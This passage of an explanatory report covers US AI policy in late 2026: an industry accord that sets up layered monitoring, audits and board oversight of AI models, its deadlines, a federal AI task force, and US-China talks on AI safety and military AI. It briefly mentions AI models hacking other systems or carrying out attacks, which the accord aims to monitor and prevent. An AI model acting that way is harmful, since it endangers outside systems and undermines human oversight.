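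1. It monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

None of these layers limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can develop it. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The final authority over each company is a committee of its own board. Even so, an auditor with real access could provide an outside judgement of whether a company had fixed a problem, which the summer's pauses lacked.

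CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These are the first deadlines under the accord that outsiders can check, though a company that misses one faces no stated penalty.

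Government pressure may come from existing law instead. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at the start of February. Part of its job is to consider whether current liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm. A company that expected to pay damages for its models' attacks would have a reason to pause whether or not it had promised to.

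### Talks with China and American opposition to brakes

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but not about limits. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

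The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in 2024, covering decisions to use nuclear weapons.

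A warning channel and shared testing methods resemble the first steps of the gradual route to a halt that Scher and colleagues propose. They are useful even if nobody goes further, because a government that understands a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But they do not yet include inspections or advance notice of large training runs, which both governments would need before either could trust the other to pause.

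At the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, Trump told the other leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He also said that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any global regulation or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His opposition makes sense for a country that expects to stay ahead, which the United States did not expect in the case of Intelsat.

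China's calls for cooperation are not calls for a cap either. Xi has mainly asked for wider access to AI, including open-source models and help for developing countries, and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Wider access would spread the technology faster. American limits on advanced chip sales to China are another source of friction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who expects both governments to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.
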